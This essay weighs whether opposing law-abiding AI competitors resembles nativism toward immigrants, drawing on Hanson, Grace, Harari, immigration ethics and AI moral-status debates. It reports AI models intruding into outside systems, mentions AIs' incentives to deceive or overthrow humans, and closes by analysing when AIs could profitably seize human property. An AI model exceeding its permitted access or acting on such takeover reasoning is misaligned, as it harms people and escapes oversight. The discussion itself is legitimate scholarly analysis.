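# Is Resisting Law-Abiding AI Competitors Like Nativism Toward Immigrants?

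## The claim, and two opposite uses of the immigrant comparison

Writers on the ethics of AI compare AIs with immigrants to reach opposite conclusions. Some economists and writers who welcome powerful AIs hold that fear of AIs that work, trade and grow rich within the law repeats an old prejudice against foreigners, meaning a hostile judgement of a group that the evidence about its members does not support. Other writers argue that the complaints opponents of immigration make about newcomers, that they take jobs, change the culture and owe their loyalty elsewhere, are true of AIs, whether or not they are true of human immigrants. Both camps are discussing lawful AI competition, in which AIs, or firms run on them, win jobs, customers, property or influence without force, theft or fraud. A related version of the welcoming argument compares AIs with our descendants instead of with foreigners.

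Suppose a new firm opens in a town with a dozen accountants. AI agents do all of its work, from bookkeeping to tax returns, and it charges a fifth of the local price. It files honest accounts, pays its taxes and keeps its contracts. Most of the townspeople switch to it, and within two years eight of the accountants have gone out of business. The firm then uses its profits to buy their empty offices and a row of houses, which it rents out. Many residents have saved money, but some of them still want to stop the firm. Their critics say they are reacting as their grandparents did to the immigrant family that undercut the local grocer.

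### What resisting the firm could mean

The residents could do at least four things, and the charge fits some of them much better than others.

They could refuse to buy from the firm. This looks the most like boycotting a foreigner's shop, and so like nativism, which means favouring established inhabitants over newcomers because the newcomers are outsiders, usually with hostility toward them. But motive still matters. A client who stays with her old accountant because she trusts him, or because she wants somebody she can take to court, is not a nativist, while one who pays more for worse work only to keep firms like this one out of town looks much like one.

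The town council could tax the firm. A tax on AI firms alone resembles a tax on foreigners, but a council might want the money to support people who have lost their livelihoods, without any ill will toward machines. Robin Hanson, an economist who makes the charge of prejudice, discusses such taxes in his April 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* and does not call them prejudiced. He doubts they would work, because the AI economy may spread very unevenly around the globe, and he prefers insurance that pays out if robots suddenly take most jobs.

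Denying AIs the right to own property or make contracts has an uglier precedent. California's Alien Land Law of 1913 barred immigrants who could not become citizens, in practice mainly Japanese farmers, from owning farmland. But the parallel holds only if the AI itself would lose the property. If a human owns the firm, the rule restricts that owner, and it is closer to a ban on a way of doing business than on a kind of person.

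Finally, people could decline to build such AIs at all. A would-be immigrant already exists, has plans, and is worse off when a country turns her away, but an AI that nobody builds never exists. This is a problem for the charge of nativism, because Hanson was mainly writing against this form of resistance. His essay answered a petition for a six-month moratorium on AI research, which ten thousand people had signed, and a call by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for an indefinite global shutdown. By Hanson's own account, these people worry most about AIs getting "out of control", which is a fear of AIs that do not obey the law. That fear alone does not clear them of the charge, since nativists too have often predicted that newcomers would turn out to be criminals, but it does make the dispute largely one about evidence.

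### Three things people call "the AI"

Whether any of this counts as hostility to a newcomer depends on what "the AI" is. A program that a human accountant buys and operates is a tool. An owner's agent decides for itself how to reach a goal it is given, but its earnings go to the person or company that runs it. An independent agent would keep its earnings and spend them on its own aims.

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, draws a similar line in her post *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026). She writes that a tool may effectively think, but it probably has no agenda and cannot act independently. A "guy", her word for an agent, has goals and acts in the world to pursue them. She expects AI guys to be worth far more economically than tools that a person has to wield, and thinks this is why companies are scrambling to turn AI into agents. Hanson treats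 AIs as comparable to labourers or to machines, depending on the context. That works well enough for an economist's forecast but less well for a moral charge like nativism, because people cannot be prejudiced against a mere tool.

Tools and owners' agents both exist in late 2026. The agents do not always behave as a law-abiding competitor would. *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, a 27 September dispatch by Florencia Pessarini of the news agency EFE, mentions that OpenAI's models intruded into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and into Australian government sites. The lawfulness of the town's firm is therefore an assumption of the example.

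Independent agents are still hypothetical. Current law generally does not let an AI own anything, so whatever an agent earns belongs to some person or company. Argentina has come closest to changing this. In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a bill that would create a corporate category for AI-operated businesses, as PYMNTS reported in *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill's "automated company" would need no employees for its ordinary operations. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as letting AI agents fill the board of directors, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

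Milei wrote in the *Financial Times* in June that human shareholders would be optional. A month later Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reported that the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Both can be true, since a company could have no human shareholders and still need a human to sign for it and answer for its debts. In August Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate, announced changes to make identifiable people responsible, but the Senate had still not settled the text in early October. Some press reports describe the bill as giving legal personality to AI. iProfesional explains more carefully that the company would hold the rights and assets, and a program such as ChatGPT would hold none.

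However, the distinction could become less meaningful. If a company has no human shareholders and its AI decides what to do with the profits, the company is effectively an independent agent. If the town's firm were such a company, no human would own the row of houses.

The same boycott can harm different parties, depending on whether the AI is a tool, an owner's agent, or an independent agent. Boycotting a tool resembles the old hostility to power looms, which may have been bad economics but was not directed at foreigners. Boycotting an owner's agent costs the owner money, and if the owner is a foreign corporation, the residents may be guilty of ordinary prejudice against foreigners. The AI itself loses something only if it is an independent agent, and even then it is wronged only if it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake.

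### The parity argument

Hanson's case rests on a demand for consistency. He objects to "othering", by which he means marking out a group as dangerously different in order to unite against it. He observes that most people now say they disapprove of othering, even of animals, yet othering AIs is becoming more respectable. He attributes this partly to prejudice, a recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and partly to fear of change. Elsewhere he has compared the attitude to fear of foreigners, but the word "nativism" does not appear in the essay.

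Hanson thinks the most likely future is a fairly ordinary one of lawful capitalism, in which many organisations supply many AIs, and competition and liability push those AIs to behave. Without any revolution, the wealth of AIs could slowly rise relative to that of humans if AIs are more patient, more productive or better protected from theft. People might live comfortably but no longer run civilisation. Hanson says many critics find this unacceptable "even if AIs earned their better positions fairly", by the rules that now decide which humans run things.

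Hanson makes a parity argument, in which two cases must be judged alike unless someone names a relevant difference between them. He does not set it out in steps, but a fair reconstruction has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Hostility toward law-abiding human newcomers is wrong when its ground is that they are outsiders.
2. Law-abiding AIs resemble law-abiding human newcomers in whatever makes that hostility wrong.
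3. So hostility toward law-abiding AIs is wrong when its ground is that they are outsiders.

The argument is valid only if the clause about outsiders appears in both the first premise and the conclusion, and popular versions tend to drop it. Premise 1 does not imply that every limit on immigration is wrong, and the conclusion does not imply that every limit on AIs is wrong. A resident who opposes the accounting firm because eight families have lost their income has given a reason other than the AI's outsider status. A defender of the argument can ask whether that is her real reason. Would she object as strongly if a young accountant from the next county had moved in, bought clever software and ruined the same eight practices? If not, the AI's outsider status seems to be part of why she objects. She might reply that the young accountant is at least a human being whose success she can be glad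 of. That reply appeals to partiality, which means giving extra weight to one's own family, group or species, and whether partiality toward the human species is justified is a separate dispute.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Judging it requires knowing why hostility to a law-abiding immigrant is wrong. One answer is that she has done nothing to deserve it, and by stipulation neither has the town's firm. Another is that fears about her rest on stereotype, and whether fears about AIs do too is a question of fact. Perhaps the most natural answer is that the hostility hurts her, and nobody knows whether anything can hurt an AI. Hanson sets this last question aside, saying that the moment when AIs turn from tools into conscious agents would not much affect his analysis. That is plausible for his forecasts of wages and wealth, but it is a large omission for the charge of prejudice,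 because people can treat AIs unjustly only if there is someone to wrong. He could fall back on the weaker charge that the fear is irrational, which requires no victim. Whether that charge holds depends on the evidence about what AIs will do.

A parity argument can also be used in reverse. Someone who is sure that a country may shut out AI competitors, and who accepts that they are just like immigrants, can conclude that the country may shut out immigrants too. The writers who use the comparison as a warning mostly avoid that conclusion by denying that the two cases are alike.

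### The comparison as a warning

The phrase "AI immigrants" had an earlier, friendly use. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, applied it to robots that would take on work people no longer want, for instance in manufacturing, according to Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” spune că inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a crea două crize pentru fiecare țară*. In his comparison, the robots are tools, or at most agents of their owners, and they compete with no one because the jobs would otherwise go unfilled.

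Later that month the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the phrase as a warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He told his audience that every country would soon face an immigration crisis, in which the immigrants would be millions of AIs that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He granted that they would bring benefits, including AI doctors, teachers and even border guards to stop human migrants. He then listed the usual complaints that immigrants take jobs, alter the culture and may be politically disloyal. "I'm not sure that's true of all human immigrants", he said, in the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), but it would "definitely" be true of AI ones. He said AIs would also change religion and romance, and suggested that parents who dislike a daughter's immigrant boyfriend might consider how they will feel about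 an AI one.

The complaint about loyalty is the most telling, because Harari says the AIs would serve a corporation or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States. Such an AI acts for its owner, so a country that distrusts it distrusts the owner, much as it might distrust a foreign company that bought its newspapers. The comparison with a migrant who has left home to make her own life is loose here.

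His main question was about AIs that are closer to independent agents. He asked the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to hold property and go to court. Corporations already have that standing, as do some rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India, but human executives and trustees have always made the decisions for them. AIs could soon make the decisions themselves. A country that refused to recognise them might still have to choose between admitting American AI-run corporations and cutting itself off from the American financial system. Harari also said that AIs are "obviously not persons" and that there is no evidence that they feel anything. If he is right, refusing them property wrongs no AI, and premise 2 fails on the point that matters most.

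He sometimes claims more than his evidence supports, as when he uses "definitely" in a forecast about jobs and culture. In the discussion after the talk, according to Digital Watch's summary, he told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against the Picts and Scots and then lost the country to them. That story is a warning about force, which lawful AI competition excludes. His reply to Milei, *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), is more relevant to the lawful case. He writes there that non-human companies would be well equipped to exploit legal loopholes to cut their costs, and that it would not be easy to stop them from doing plainly illegal things.

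Grace makes the comparison more systematically. In *AI: Artificial Immigrants* (2026) she calls advanced AI the embodiment of immigration "as envisioned in the conservative nightmare". In that nightmare, a society that expects cheap labour lets in a crowd of new agents who do not clearly share its values. They undercut wages and put locals out of work. Over time they gain power in the economy, politics and culture until they control everything and sideline the original population, including those who first profited from their labour. Meanwhile half of the locals may befriend the newcomers and try to hand everything over to them.

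Grace takes no position on whether this describes human migration, but she thinks it does describe future AI, and that the AI version is worse. Foreigners presumably share a great deal with locals because both are human, whereas AIs could have radically alien values. AIs can also undercut local wages far more than any migrant could, will probably be more competent, and would arrive in enormous numbers. Grace adds that AIs are probably not conscious, and that if they aren't, their "lives" are probably worth nothing. The gains to the newcomers, which are a major part of the usual case for open borders, would then not count.

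Grace's fifth item, the locals pushed aside by competitors who gain power over time, is close to the outcome that Hanson concedes might follow from lawful competition. They disagree less about whether humans could lose their leading place than about whether that would be bad. Grace does not object to newcomers or cheap labour as such. In her April post she says that an ocean of new cognitive labour would by itself be "actively great", and that the danger comes from most of it being controlled by agents whose values nobody knows.

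In their uses of the comparison, Hanson and Grace disagree about what our ignorance of AI implies. Hanson thinks we fear AIs because we know little about them, as happens with foreigners. Grace thinks our ignorance is itself a reason for caution. Hanson's diagnosis is usually the better one for human strangers, because someone who knows nothing else about an immigrant still knows that she is human and can infer a great deal from that. We have much less to go on when judging a new AI.

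## When is keeping a newcomer out unjust?

California's law barring Japanese immigrants from owning farmland did several kinds of harm. It kept families from owning the farms they wanted. Many of its supporters despised those families, often because of false beliefs about them. Landowners lost willing buyers, and everyone else lost whatever good farmers would have grown on the land.

Nativism can injure the person kept out, involve hostility or false beliefs among those who keep her out, and reduce trade, which hurts everybody. These usually occur together, so critics of nativism seldom have to say which of them makes it wrong. For AIs the distinction matters a great deal, because banning the town's accounting firm would cost its clients money whether or not the firm's AI has any interests of its own.

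### The case for open borders

The philosophical case for open borders starts from the harm done to the people kept out. Joseph Carens (1987) wrote in *Aliens and Citizens* that "borders have guards and the guards have guns", and most of the people those guards turn back are ordinary and peaceful. Carens compares citizenship in a rich democracy to feudal privilege, since people inherit it and it greatly improves their chances in life. Huemer (2010), in *Is There a Right to Immigrate?*, similarly begins with the million or more people the United States expelled each year and the others who died trying to get in.

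Carens argues from theories of justice that disagree about much else. Robert Nozick held that a state may only protect individual rights, including the right to make voluntary bargains. If an American farmer wants to hire Mexican workers, a government that stops them violates the rights of both. American workers may lose out, but Nozick explicitly denied that anyone has a right to protection from competition.

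John Rawls asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, talents or beliefs. He applied this test within a single country, but Carens extends it to the world, so the people choosing do not know their nationality either. Any of them might turn out to be poor and on the wrong side of a border, so Carens thinks they would protect the freedom to migrate. Like freedom of religion, it might prove essential to someone's plan of life. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, would count a local worker's lost wages against open borders, but they would give the migrant's gains the same weight.

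The arguments from Rawls and from utilitarianism apply only if the newcomer has a life to plan or welfare to add to the total. Nozick's argument doesn't require this, because keeping the newcomer out also wrongs the farmer who wants to hire him. If his argument works, a town that bans the AI accounting firm wrongs the residents who want to hire it, even if the AI has no mind. But the argument works only for people who accept his minimal state, and it would also condemn tariffs, professional licensing and much of labour law.

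Carens himself accepts some limits on immigration. He allows them where open entry would break down public order, on which everyone's liberty depends. He thinks the number of people who want to move to a rich country might have that effect. But the government must have evidence that makes disorder a reasonable expectation, and it may restrict entry only as far as order requires. Riots by citizens who hate the newcomers do not count as disorder for this purpose. He notes that nineteenth-century opponents of Catholic and Jewish immigration wrongly called those groups a threat to democratic institutions. A limit on AIs that met his conditions would be no more nativist than the limits on people that he accepts.

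### The case for a right to exclude

Other philosophers give communities much more freedom to choose whom to admit. Michael Walzer, in *Membership*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice*, compares countries with neighbourhoods, which anyone may move into, with clubs, whose members decide whom to admit, and with families, which have duties to relatives outside the household. He denies that a country could be just a large neighbourhood. He expects that if states opened their borders completely, local people would organise to keep strangers out, creating "a thousand petty fortresses". He thinks a distinctive culture needs limits on entry at some level, and that the state is the right one.

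Carens replies that cities and provinces already have open borders and keep their characters anyway. New York and Waycross, Georgia, remain very different, though people can move freely between them. And when Californians wanted to keep out poor Oklahomans during the Depression, the country did not think they had the right to. This is a good reply to the claim that a culture needs closed borders to survive, but it doesn't fully answer Walzer, who could say that people can move freely inside the United States because the country as a whole does not admit everyone.

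Walzer thinks a country's right to exclude has limits. His principle of mutual aid requires people to help strangers in urgent need when they can do so without much burden to themselves. He doubts that we would accuse thousands of famine victims of aggression if they fought their way into the empty land of "White Australia", which then admitted only Europeans. He also discusses Americans who wanted to restrict immigration around 1920 to defend a homogeneous white and Protestant nation. He says this idea of the nation was plausibly unjust as well as inaccurate, because many citizens were neither. He can therefore accept that a country may choose its members and still call some of its choices bigoted.

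David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, defends limits on immigration partly by appeal to citizens' shared public culture, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immigration* (2010) lists preserving culture as its first argument for closed borders. Christopher Heath Wellman's *Immigration and freedom of association* (2008) does not rely on culture. Michael Blake's review of a later book, *Debating the Ethics of Immigration*, lays out Wellman's argument in three steps: legitimate states are entitled to self-determination, self-determination includes freedom of association, and freedom of association includes the freedom not to associate. Wellman compares this to marriage, where the right to marry is only a right to marry someone who is willing. He holds that rich countries still owe a great deal to the global poor, but may meet that duty by helping abroad instead of letting people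 in.

Critics dispute Wellman's step from individuals to states. Phillip Cole, his co-author and opponent in the book, points out that a person can live comfortably without a spouse but needs a state to live safely. Vinx (2015), in *Does Freedom of Association Justify Restrictions on Immigration?*, argues that Wellman relies on an account of collective rights that does not fit a state.

These arguments are about membership, but the accounting firm only wants to sell bookkeeping. A right to choose one's fellow citizens bears directly on whether AIs should vote or sit on the town council, but only loosely on whether they may do somebody's tax return. A libertarian writer on Econlib, an economics website, agrees with a conservative friend that "The right to associate is the right to exclude". But a client who wants to hire the firm is also choosing whom to associate with, and banning the firm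 overrides her choice.

If Carens is right about public order, or Walzer about membership, people can restrict newcomers, including AIs, without being prejudiced. Anyone who argues that resisting law-abiding AI competitors is like nativism therefore has to show that the particular reasons given for resisting them are false or are pretexts, as Walzer does with the restrictionists of 1920.

### Can an AI be injured?

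The injury carries over to AIs only if they have moral status. Cass Sunstein, in *Who Has Rights?*, makes this depend on emotion. He broadens Jeremy Bentham's question about animals, "Can they suffer?", and holds that beings have rights if and only if they can have emotions of any kind, including joy and boredom. An AI that only mimics emotions has no rights, and protecting itself would not give it any, since an airplane can do that too. An AI that really felt distress would have at least a right not to be treated cruelly. Sunstein admits that he is offering a picture he hopes readers will find congenial, and that he could say little to someone who preferred another.

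Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, try to rely on less. Their argument runs as follows.

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. There are possible AIs that do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
3. So there are possible AIs that deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

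This parity argument has the same form as the one about foreigners. Schwitzgebel and Garza leave open what counts as a relevant difference, except that they think only psychological and social facts can matter directly. On their view, being made of silicon matters only if it changes what a being thinks or feels, or how it relates to others. The conclusion is deliberately weak. The AIs in the second premise have human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering, so someone could accept every step and still believe that no AI built so far deserves any consideration.

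In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Matthew Barnett wants AIs to have more than protection. He says advocates usually ask people to treat AIs well, as they might treat children or animals. But he expects future AIs to make long-term plans, bargain and use the courts, and so to resemble adults, who need control over their own lives more than they need care. He calls AIs' present legal status "functionally equivalent to slavery". When a commenter objected that moral worth depends on sentience, Barnett replied that he sees no real boundary between sentient and non-sentient things and cares more about preferences. An AI could show strong preferences in its behaviour even if it had no inner experience.

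Another exchange in the comments shows a problem with that answer. A reader asked whether corporations would then have moral worth too, since they consistently prefer profit. Barnett replied that a corporation's preferences are mostly those of its shareholders. But the same could be true of an AI that works as its owner's agent. If the accounting firm's AI "wants" more clients only because its owner set it that goal, the preference seems to be the owner's.

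Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, argue that the debate over robot rights distracts from human welfare, and describe it as at best "First World philosophical musings" remote from what people actually face. They also say that talk of enslaving a robot humanises it first. That is a fair warning about Barnett's comparison, since a machine can be a slave only if it is somebody. This warning does not refute Schwitzgebel and Garza, whose argument concerns machines that may never exist.

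Nobody has a reliable test for whether a particular AI feels anything. Its words are poor evidence, because developers train these systems on human writing, and a system that feels nothing could still learn to write as though it did.

### What is left if it cannot

If AIs have no interests, keeping them out injures no AI, and both the hostility and the lost trade need to be reassessed.

People can hold false and hostile beliefs about things that have no feelings. Someone who thinks a neighbour's radio is possessed is mistaken, but she doesn't wrong the radio. If she smashes it, she wrongs the neighbour who owns it. Hostility toward AIs can likewise harm the people who own, build or use them.

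Bryan Caplan, an economist who favours open borders, has a test for hostility that people will not admit to. In a 2016 post on Econlib, he lists the popular complaints about immigrants: they hurt low-skilled workers, live on welfare, commit crimes, and do not learn English or assimilate. None of these applies to Canadians, he says, yet Americans do not favour open borders with Canada. He concludes that the real reason for opposing open borders is xenophobia.

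Some of Caplan's readers disagreed. One said that the motive is protectionism, a wish to keep competitors away from "their" jobs, rather than phobia. Another pointed out that newcomers gain influence over a government that has great power over everyone else. These objections are reasonable, because Caplan's test shows only that his list of worries is incomplete. Likewise, residents who would still oppose the accounting firm after every stated worry about it was gone might be hostile to AIs, or they might have a reason that nobody had listed yet.

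The objection that a ban blocks beneficial trade applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on AIs having minds. Suppose human accountants charged $1,000 for a tax return and the AI firm charges $200, which just covers its costs. A ban costs each client $800, but a human accountant gets the work back. If she could have earned $600 in those hours at another job, the ban makes her $400 better off, and the town as a whole loses $400 on every return. If she could have found no other work, she gains the whole $1,000, and the town gains $200 as long as her free time is worth nothing to her. So the strength of the objection depends on what displaced people can do next. Barnett also gives a practical argument for granting AIs some legal rights even if they have no moral worth, because they would then have less incentive to deceive or overthrow us.

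### Turning someone away and never making them

Another of Caplan's examples shows that people who would prefer that nobody build powerful AIs can't dismiss these questions just because an AI that is never built cannot be injured. In the example, which his fellow economist Scott Sumner quoted on Econlib in 2014, Caplan imagines a "Eugenic America" that forbids citizens with below-median incomes to have children. Enforcement is imperfect, and 5% of children are born "illegal". Liberals want an amnesty for these children and stricter enforcement in future, while conservatives oppose the amnesty. Somebody suggests letting talented poor people have children. Then a libertarian proposes letting any woman who wants a baby have one, and everybody is appalled.

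Caplan did not mention immigration, but his readers saw the comparison at once. Sumner concluded that his gut reaction to open borders was unreliable, because respectable people in the eugenic country would have felt the same way about free births. He was still not convinced that borders should be open.

The regime is plainly unjust. Its victims are the poor couples it forbids to have a child and the children who are born anyway. The children it prevents are not victims, since they never exist. Sumner gives a real case of a child born anyway. Li Xue, a twenty-year-old woman in Beijing, was born in violation of China's one-child policy, and officials refused to register her. She could not go to school, and later she could not get a job, marry or buy a train ticket.

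Walzer says that ethnic quotas for births would require an unacceptable degree of coercion, "the dominance of political power over kinship and love". Blake makes a similar point against Wellman. He argues that even a majority that is alarmed by a minority's birth rate and cares deeply about the country's future may not impose contraception. The right to control membership must therefore sometimes give way to other rights, and he thinks the claims of people at the border could be among them. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, who defends a right to exclude, says that a view based on free association can distinguish newcomers who are born in a country from those who travel to it.

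In all these cases, the complaint belongs to the living people whom the state coerces. A ban on building AIs would coerce engineers, companies and customers. They have a real interest in making and buying what they like, but it is much weaker than the interest in having a child, and governments override it for drugs, aircraft and weapons. The eugenic regime also insults poor people who are already alive by telling them the country wants no more of their kind. A ban on new AIs would insult existing AIs in this way only if they could be insulted. Writers who regard AIs as our descendants would want to argue that the two cases are more alike.

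If our duty is simply to maximise pleasure, a familiar view, then an unbuilt happy AI is a loss in itself. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that we might then have to fill the solar system with blissful machines, even if that meant giving up our own existence. Most philosophers reject so simple a view. Even on that view, leaving a happy AI unbuilt makes the world worse without wronging anyone in particular.

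AIs that are already running are more like Li Xue. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a fully human mind that costs its owner $10 a month to maintain. The owner decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead, and when the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son to buy a boat, reasoning that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that we would owe such a robot more than we owe a human stranger, because we would be responsible for its existence and much of its character.

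If they are right, the immigrant comparison understates what a conscious AI is owed. Walzer says a country may refuse strangers, but once it has let them in to live and work, it must let them become citizens. A country that built conscious AIs, put them to work and kept all their earnings would be more like a country with permanent guest workers than one with a closed border.

The town's firm is an awkward case because its AI may already be working in another city when it asks to do business in this one. Refusing the AI would then differ from declining to create it. But the refusal might not hurt the AI much if it has plenty of clients elsewhere.

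Some of the people who take AIs' interests most seriously would like fewer AIs. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against designing any whose moral status is unclear. A commenter on Barnett's post would prefer that we never create artificial sentience, and compares this to going back to the 1940s and preventing factory farming. It is hard to call this position hostile to AIs.

### Preferring one's own species

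The residents might admit that the AI has interests but still favour the human accountants because they are human. Critics would call this speciesism, which 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* describes as typically putting the interests of one's own species ahead of those of others. Richard Ryder, who coined the word, compared it with racism in a 1971 essay, and predicted in a passage quoted in *Science and Speciesism* that enlightened people might one day detest both equally. Peter Singer made the charge famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which argues that similar interests deserve equal weight regardless of species. Sunstein says that counting other creatures for much less "sounds like self-dealing", and asks how anyone could defend it except by insisting on it.

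Singer's principle applies to the AI only if the AI has interests. Someone who gives no weight to a program without feelings is not a speciesist in his sense.

The best-known defence of preferring humans is Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*. Williams argues that human beings matter more to us, and that this is reason enough to prefer them. He does not claim that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he does not think the universe has one. If we hear that there are people in a burning building, we need no further reason to try to rescue them. Racists, by contrast, usually offer further reasons, which are false.

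Williams liked to test the idea on aliens. In a 2002 lecture at Princeton, he observed that films tend to show aliens as either monsters who want to wipe us out or cute creatures who are really human underneath, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002). If the monsters attacked, he thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). A law-abiding AI more closely resembles the aliens in his essay who look revolting but mean well and simply want to live near us. Williams does not think their good intentions would settle whether we must put up with them.

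Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, tries to answer several objections on Williams's behalf. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism, and that species membership is arbitrary. Schwitzgebel and Garza illustrate the second point with a society in which some people have artificial brains and nobody knows it, including the people themselves. It would be cruel to treat a friend as mattering less once you discovered that her brain was artificial. I think most readers will agree, and if they do, being human cannot by itself matter as much as Williams thinks.

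## Are law-abiding AIs like law-abiding foreigners?

Robin Hanson's case for welcoming AIs starts from the claim that people need their neighbours to be good at something and to obey the law. If that is all we ask of foreigners, he sees little reason to ask more of AIs.

### Choosing neighbours, and choosing where to retire

In a 2009 blog post, Hanson reported asking his law and economics students what kind of robots they would like around in the future. Most wanted feeble ones that would stay below humans in status, be easy to kill and have no values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose every human privilege. He concluded that hostility to robots is even stronger than hostility to immigrants.

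Hanson thinks the students chose badly even from a selfish point of view. Someone who has to leave her country wants a place that will pay for her skills, where the things she likes are cheap and thieves and killers are rare. She does not look for a country full of sickly, stupid people she can look down on, or choose by reading surveys of national values. Hanson says we should judge people who want to join us in the same way. Their tastes matter only a little. A newcomer who loves our favourite hiking trail makes it more crowded, while one who loves our favourite food gives shops a reason to stock it. If newcomers get what they want by trading for it, the rest of their aims hardly concern us. He makes exceptions for newcomers who can vote, because they might overturn the laws that let the natives prosper, and for very unhappy newcomers, who might revolt.

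All this applies while AIs are not vastly more capable than people. Hanson compares our later situation, when humans have few skills left to sell, to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree cares about prices, friends and safety, and much less about whether the locals would hire her. Hanson expects the economy then to be so rich that human savings would buy a comfortable but not central place in it.

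In the early period the AIs are like immigrants, but in the later one we are like foreigners, living on our savings under laws that AIs enforce. The charge of nativism fits only the early period. A retiree who decides against moving to a country because she doubts that its courts would protect a foreigner's house is not prejudiced against its people, and she is using Hanson's own criteria. People who would rather not build far more capable AIs are in a similar position, and they can still choose not to build them.

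### Three reasons to fear foreigners

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that a much more capable AI could be disastrous for us without being hostile. Chalmers wrote that if it valued science but was neutral about human existence, we could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson calls this "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values" and says it is common among people who know little economics. He finds only three standard reasons to fear foreigners in Chalmers's argument.

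One reason people fear AIs is that they are strangers. Hanson thinks our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger was probably the safest policy. That explains the fear but does not justify it now, because people have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties. Strangers can use these methods without sharing values, as long as they can translate each other's language and know what behaviour to expect from each other. Today's AIs clearly meet the language condition, but whether we can predict their behaviour is less clear.

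Another worry is that foreigners may grow rich and outbid us. Hanson gives the example of people a century ago who loved working with horses and could foresee the car. They could expect their relative wages to fall, and the horses did far worse, since most could not earn their keep. He adds that this problem can be worse when the foreigners are similar to us. If you want a house by the sea, you should hope that your rich neighbours prefer the mountains. As for the worry that our descendants will starve, he says that modest savings now and secure property later should be enough to support them.

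Most people would need more than modest savings. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, someone who needs $20,000 a year to live on must own $400,000. If AIs made the economy grow so fast that returns reached 20%, $100,000 would be enough, provided that food and land did not also become more expensive. Someone with no savings gets nothing at any rate of return. The horses also fit Chalmers's worry better than Hanson acknowledges. Nobody wished them harm, but they lost the work that fed them and owned nothing.

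The last reason is war and theft. Hanson accepts that foreigners sometimes attack, and that nobody can guarantee the long decline in violence will continue. But he says that large societies keep the peace by making commitments and watching one another's important actions, and that sympathy and similarity matter little. He therefore thinks we should work on better ways to coordinate, and that the possibility of a foreign country robbing us one day would be a terrible reason to exterminate its people now. This is a good reply to someone who wants to destroy existing AIs that have interests, but a much weaker one to someone who wants to postpone building such AIs.

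Hanson concludes that until someone gives a credible reason to fear robots more than other foreigners, we should treat them like other foreigners, cautiously but expecting to gain from trade. After some readers took him to mean that AIs were harmless, he added a note saying that he thinks robots can be dangerous and that their values make some difference, but that worrying about how much those values differ from ours distracts people from better precautions. He recommends that humans and robots live intermingled and settle disputes through the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible.

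### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Hanson's proposal relies on AIs having a selfish reason to respect human property. If AIs settle disputes among themselves under the same law that protects us, an AI that robs humans weakens the law that protects its own wealth.

Grace examined this idea in early replies to Hanson. She began with one powerful AI and one human, whose land would be worth $100,000 to the AI and would cost $10,000 to seize. If the AI left the human alone, the human would use the land to produce goods worth $60,000. Theft would net the AI $90,000, more than the goods are worth, so it pays. By this reasoning, once machines use land much better than people do, robbing almost anybody pays.

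But Grace thought the calculation misleading, because there would be many AIs. By "law" she means a very large group's commitment to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. A plotter who wants to break that commitment has to recruit a majority before anybody reports him, and everyone he approaches risks punishment. If the plot succeeds, its members belong to a smaller group that has just shown it will rob minorities, and many of them may be robbed next. Neither obstacle depends on human nature. Compassion and conformity also help hold human societies together, but Grace did not assume that AIs would have as much of them as humans do. To judge how much compassion matters, she considered people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought the law usually protects even them to a large extent, but admitted she had not looked into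 it closely.

Grace described two situations in which taking human property could still benefit AIs. In one, a single AI, or a few acting together, is stronger than everyone else combined and so doesn't need to recruit a majority. In the other, society divides cleanly into humans and AIs. Each AI can then guess which side the others will take, so taking property requires less plotting. The division also gives the AIs an obvious place to stop, so each is less afraid of being the next target. She therefore hoped for a great variety of robots and robot-human mixtures, with trade and friendship across any line, and warned against giving humans and AIs different laws. On this view, a tax on AI firms alone might be imprudent even if it wronged nobody.

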